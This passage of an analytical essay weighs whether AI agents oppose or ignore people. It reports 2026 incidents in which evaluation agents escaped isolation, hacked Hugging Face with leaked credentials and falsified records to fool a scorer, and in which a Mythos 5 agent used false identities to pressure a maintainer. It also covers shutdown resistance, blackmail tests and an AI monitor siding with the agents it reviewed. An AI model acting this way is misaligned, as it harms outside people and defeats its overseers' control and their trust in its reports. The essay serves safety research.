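| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |
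| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The first two AIs have the same average squared error, but an operator would worry about them for different reasons. *The Hot Mess of AI* associates failures from bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective, and compares failures from variance to industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. If this carried over to advanced AI, more of its failures would resemble Christiano's benign failures, which could still be deadly.

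Measuring incoherence is less helpful for telling opposition from indifference. A consistent error doesn't show that anyone is deceiving the operator, since silt in a sensor can produce the same false reading every day. Inconsistent methods don't rule out deception either. An AI might falsify a river gauge on Monday, block a phone call on Tuesday and slow the pumps before an inspection on Wednesday, all for one purpose. Its actions would look erratic, but their effect on what the operator believes about the river would be consistent. Researchers therefore have to choose which outcome to measure before they can use incoherence as evidence about a system's goals.

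### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 used a variety of such methods. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an AI agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without access to the public internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that they got around these controls, ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

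METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

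#### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents on the message board soon found another way to work out the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents tried to find out how to fool the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

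METR had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other agents' attempts;
- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that agents could share;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The classifier labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and notes that an agent might want records because they would reveal how the scorer worked.

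An earlier account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* said that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The two motives would lead to different behavior. Agents that wanted solutions should have lost interest if someone gave them the answers, whereas agents that already had their flags should have stopped only when they learned how the scorer worked or that it would accept those flags. Nobody ran this test, and METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

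One agent's behavior is weak evidence that it was indifferent to Hugging Face rather than opposed to it. This agent, which had assigned work to many others, sent some of them to look for a connection it hoped existed between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in its evaluation. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to stop there. But the agent's record ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of computing budget. Most of the wider decline in activity is even less informative, because a large group of agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR couldn't determine.

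#### Bystanders, means and obstacles

The incident and the events that led to it harmed several groups of people, who had different parts in the agents' plans:

| People affected | What happened | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who relied on an internal software server | Heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable on July 4 | Side effect |
| Hugging Face users who had accidentally exposed their credentials | Agents used the credentials to get in | Means |
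| Hugging Face, as a possible source of information | Agents copied its code and data | Means |
| Security staff at both companies | Agents got around the controls they had set up | Obstacle |

The outage was clearly a side effect, because it gained the agents nothing and prompted an investigation that shut down the message board they were using.

OpenAI then removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and restarted its evaluations on July 7. By July 8, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and a separate flaw that let them reach the internet. The fixes had also removed something useful to the agents, so this apparent opposition could be a false alarm, like the river AI's response to the limiter.

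The agents' efforts to falsify their own records are better evidence, because an automated scorer, like the operator's second gauge, doesn't take away any resource. METR found clear signs of falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, though all the falsifications appeared to be small tests. Whenever the agents explained the falsification, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. But OpenAI's staff relied on the scores to find out what their models could do, so an agent that fooled the scorer would have defeated that purpose.

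#### Agents that gave up their own runs

The incident is also evidence about self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, usually because they thought they could no longer pass. One had a large budget left and hesitated, then decided that its prospects were close to zero and that a sacrifice was rational. Another canceled a planned experiment to avoid the risk of spoiling its own result. Both decisions fit an agent that values staying in operation only while doing so is useful.

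The evidence fits less well with the idea that each agent cared only about its own task. The volunteers gained nothing from what the others learned, and several described their help as altruistic. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. OpenAI adds that the research model had trained during a period when an earlier message board was in use. The agents may therefore have cooperated partly out of a trained habit that carried over into a situation where nobody wanted it, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose.

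### The maintainer who refused

In the same month, an agent in a British government test tried to deceive a particular person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 runs.

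In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

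The maintainer was a means because the agent needed someone to approve its changes. He was also an obstacle, since the agent had to get past his judgment and would have done better with a maintainer who approved changes without reading them. People to whom the agent sent malicious files were also means, because it wanted them or their coding assistants to run the files. Anyone else who later installed the altered software would probably have been a bystander, since nothing in AISI's account suggests that the agent needed them.

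AISI calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task, and OpenAI likewise describes its agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. This is accurate in the sense that nobody had asked for deception, but it could suggest that the deception was a side effect. In the maintainer's case, it was part of the plan. The agent would have had no use for the false identities if his approval had been certain. It intended to mislead him, although that was not its final goal.

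The agent's response to the public challenge also makes this a clearer case of opposition than most of the experiments, because the agent changed its methods when the maintainer and the people around him reacted. In the shutdown test, by contrast, Gemini faced one fixed message.

In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more creative and less acceptable methods, which is consistent with what happened at OpenAI. An impossible task may make unauthorized action more likely, but agents also took such action in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

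### What stated reasoning can prove

Much of the evidence about motive comes from a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out what to do. This text is most useful when it suggests an experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that when Gemini failed to comply with the shutdown message, it wrote about needing to complete its task or save its progress. If this was its real reason, telling it that shutdown mattered more than the task should have changed its behavior, and so should letting it finish first. Both did, which supports the explanation suggested by its reasoning.

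Anthropic's blackmail results show why it is hard to rely on a model's text alone. The model gave different reasons for the same action in different runs, including rules that didn't exist. Some of these reasons may have been the real cause, while others may have been justifications for something the model was already likely to do. If a stated reason was a cause, removing it should reduce blackmail in the runs where the model would otherwise have given it. For example, researchers could give the model a way to verify its successor's priorities, then see whether blackmail became less common in the runs where it might otherwise have complained that it couldn't check them.

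A model that expects someone to read its reasoning may also write it with the reader in mind. The ExploitGym records are better evidence than usual because the agents made little effort to disguise their thoughts, though they worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer. One agent supposed that its thoughts might not be logged. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which may be why the agents weren't concerned about theirs. They wrote openly that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so there is less reason to suspect that they were hiding a worse motive.

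Conclusions are harder to draw from what the agents didn't write. METR found that they often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about evading humans. Yet some gave malicious changes dull, misleading descriptions, which seem designed to look innocent to whoever reviewed them. An agent can do something that deceives people without writing that it wants to. Similarly, METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. The search shows what the agents failed to do, but not whether they had rejected the idea or never thought of it.

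There was also too much text for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The records of what the agents did, such as copying private code, depend less on this analysis than the counts of their motives do.

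### Whether the models were playing a role

Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and a test can resemble the opening of a story. If an AI discovers an executive's affair on the day he plans to replace it, readers would expect blackmail. One objection is therefore that the model is producing what seems to fit the story, so the experiment shows little about what it would do elsewhere.

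The shutdown tests provide some support. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the reasoning from its own runs, and checked a sample by hand. Without an instruction about shutdown, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. With an instruction to comply, such doubts appeared in 89% of the remaining failures. Gemini disobeyed that instruction without expressing them in only about 2% of runs.

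A commenter compared the test to an ordinary math quiz, where a student told to let anyone take their pen would hardly hide it. A co-author of the post replied that an escape room was a closer comparison. A player who finds a key and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game may reasonably assume that the warning is part of the puzzle. The comparisons matter because whether Gemini was opposing the user depends on what it believed the user wanted. If it believed it was supposed to find a way around the shutdown, it was trying to help and had misunderstood. It was opposing the user if it knew that the user wanted it to stop.

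The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not misunderstood in this way. In the sample of transcripts METR checked, agents often recognized that their behavior was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Still, these agents had been asked to behave as hackers in ExploitGym, which may have made further hacking seem more natural.

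The case of the maintainer is less clear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent wrote that GitHub, where it was posting its changes, was probably real, but it seems to have decided that the developers it was dealing with were part of the test. AISI says its evidence is mixed and it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects. The maintainer would have been in the same danger whatever the agent believed. But if the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, it didn't intend to deceive a real person, much as an actor with a gun he believes is a prop doesn't intend to shoot anyone.

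The role-play objection weakens the inference that a model has a lasting desire to survive or to hurt people. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a model playing a deceptive character can deceive real people if it has access to real accounts. A model might also behave worse when it believes the stakes are real. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the scenario was real than when it wrote that the scenario was a test. We would expect the reverse if it were blackmailing people only because it recognized the scenario as fiction.

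That comparison has a weakness, because Anthropic didn't decide which runs would convince the model. Something else about a run, such as how carefully the model read the emails, might have affected both its belief and its choice. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the same scenario with and without signs that it is artificial, such as implausible names or an unusually convenient secret, while keeping the model's goal and options unchanged. Less blackmail in the more realistic versions would support the role-play explanation, while more would mean that laboratory tests understate the danger.
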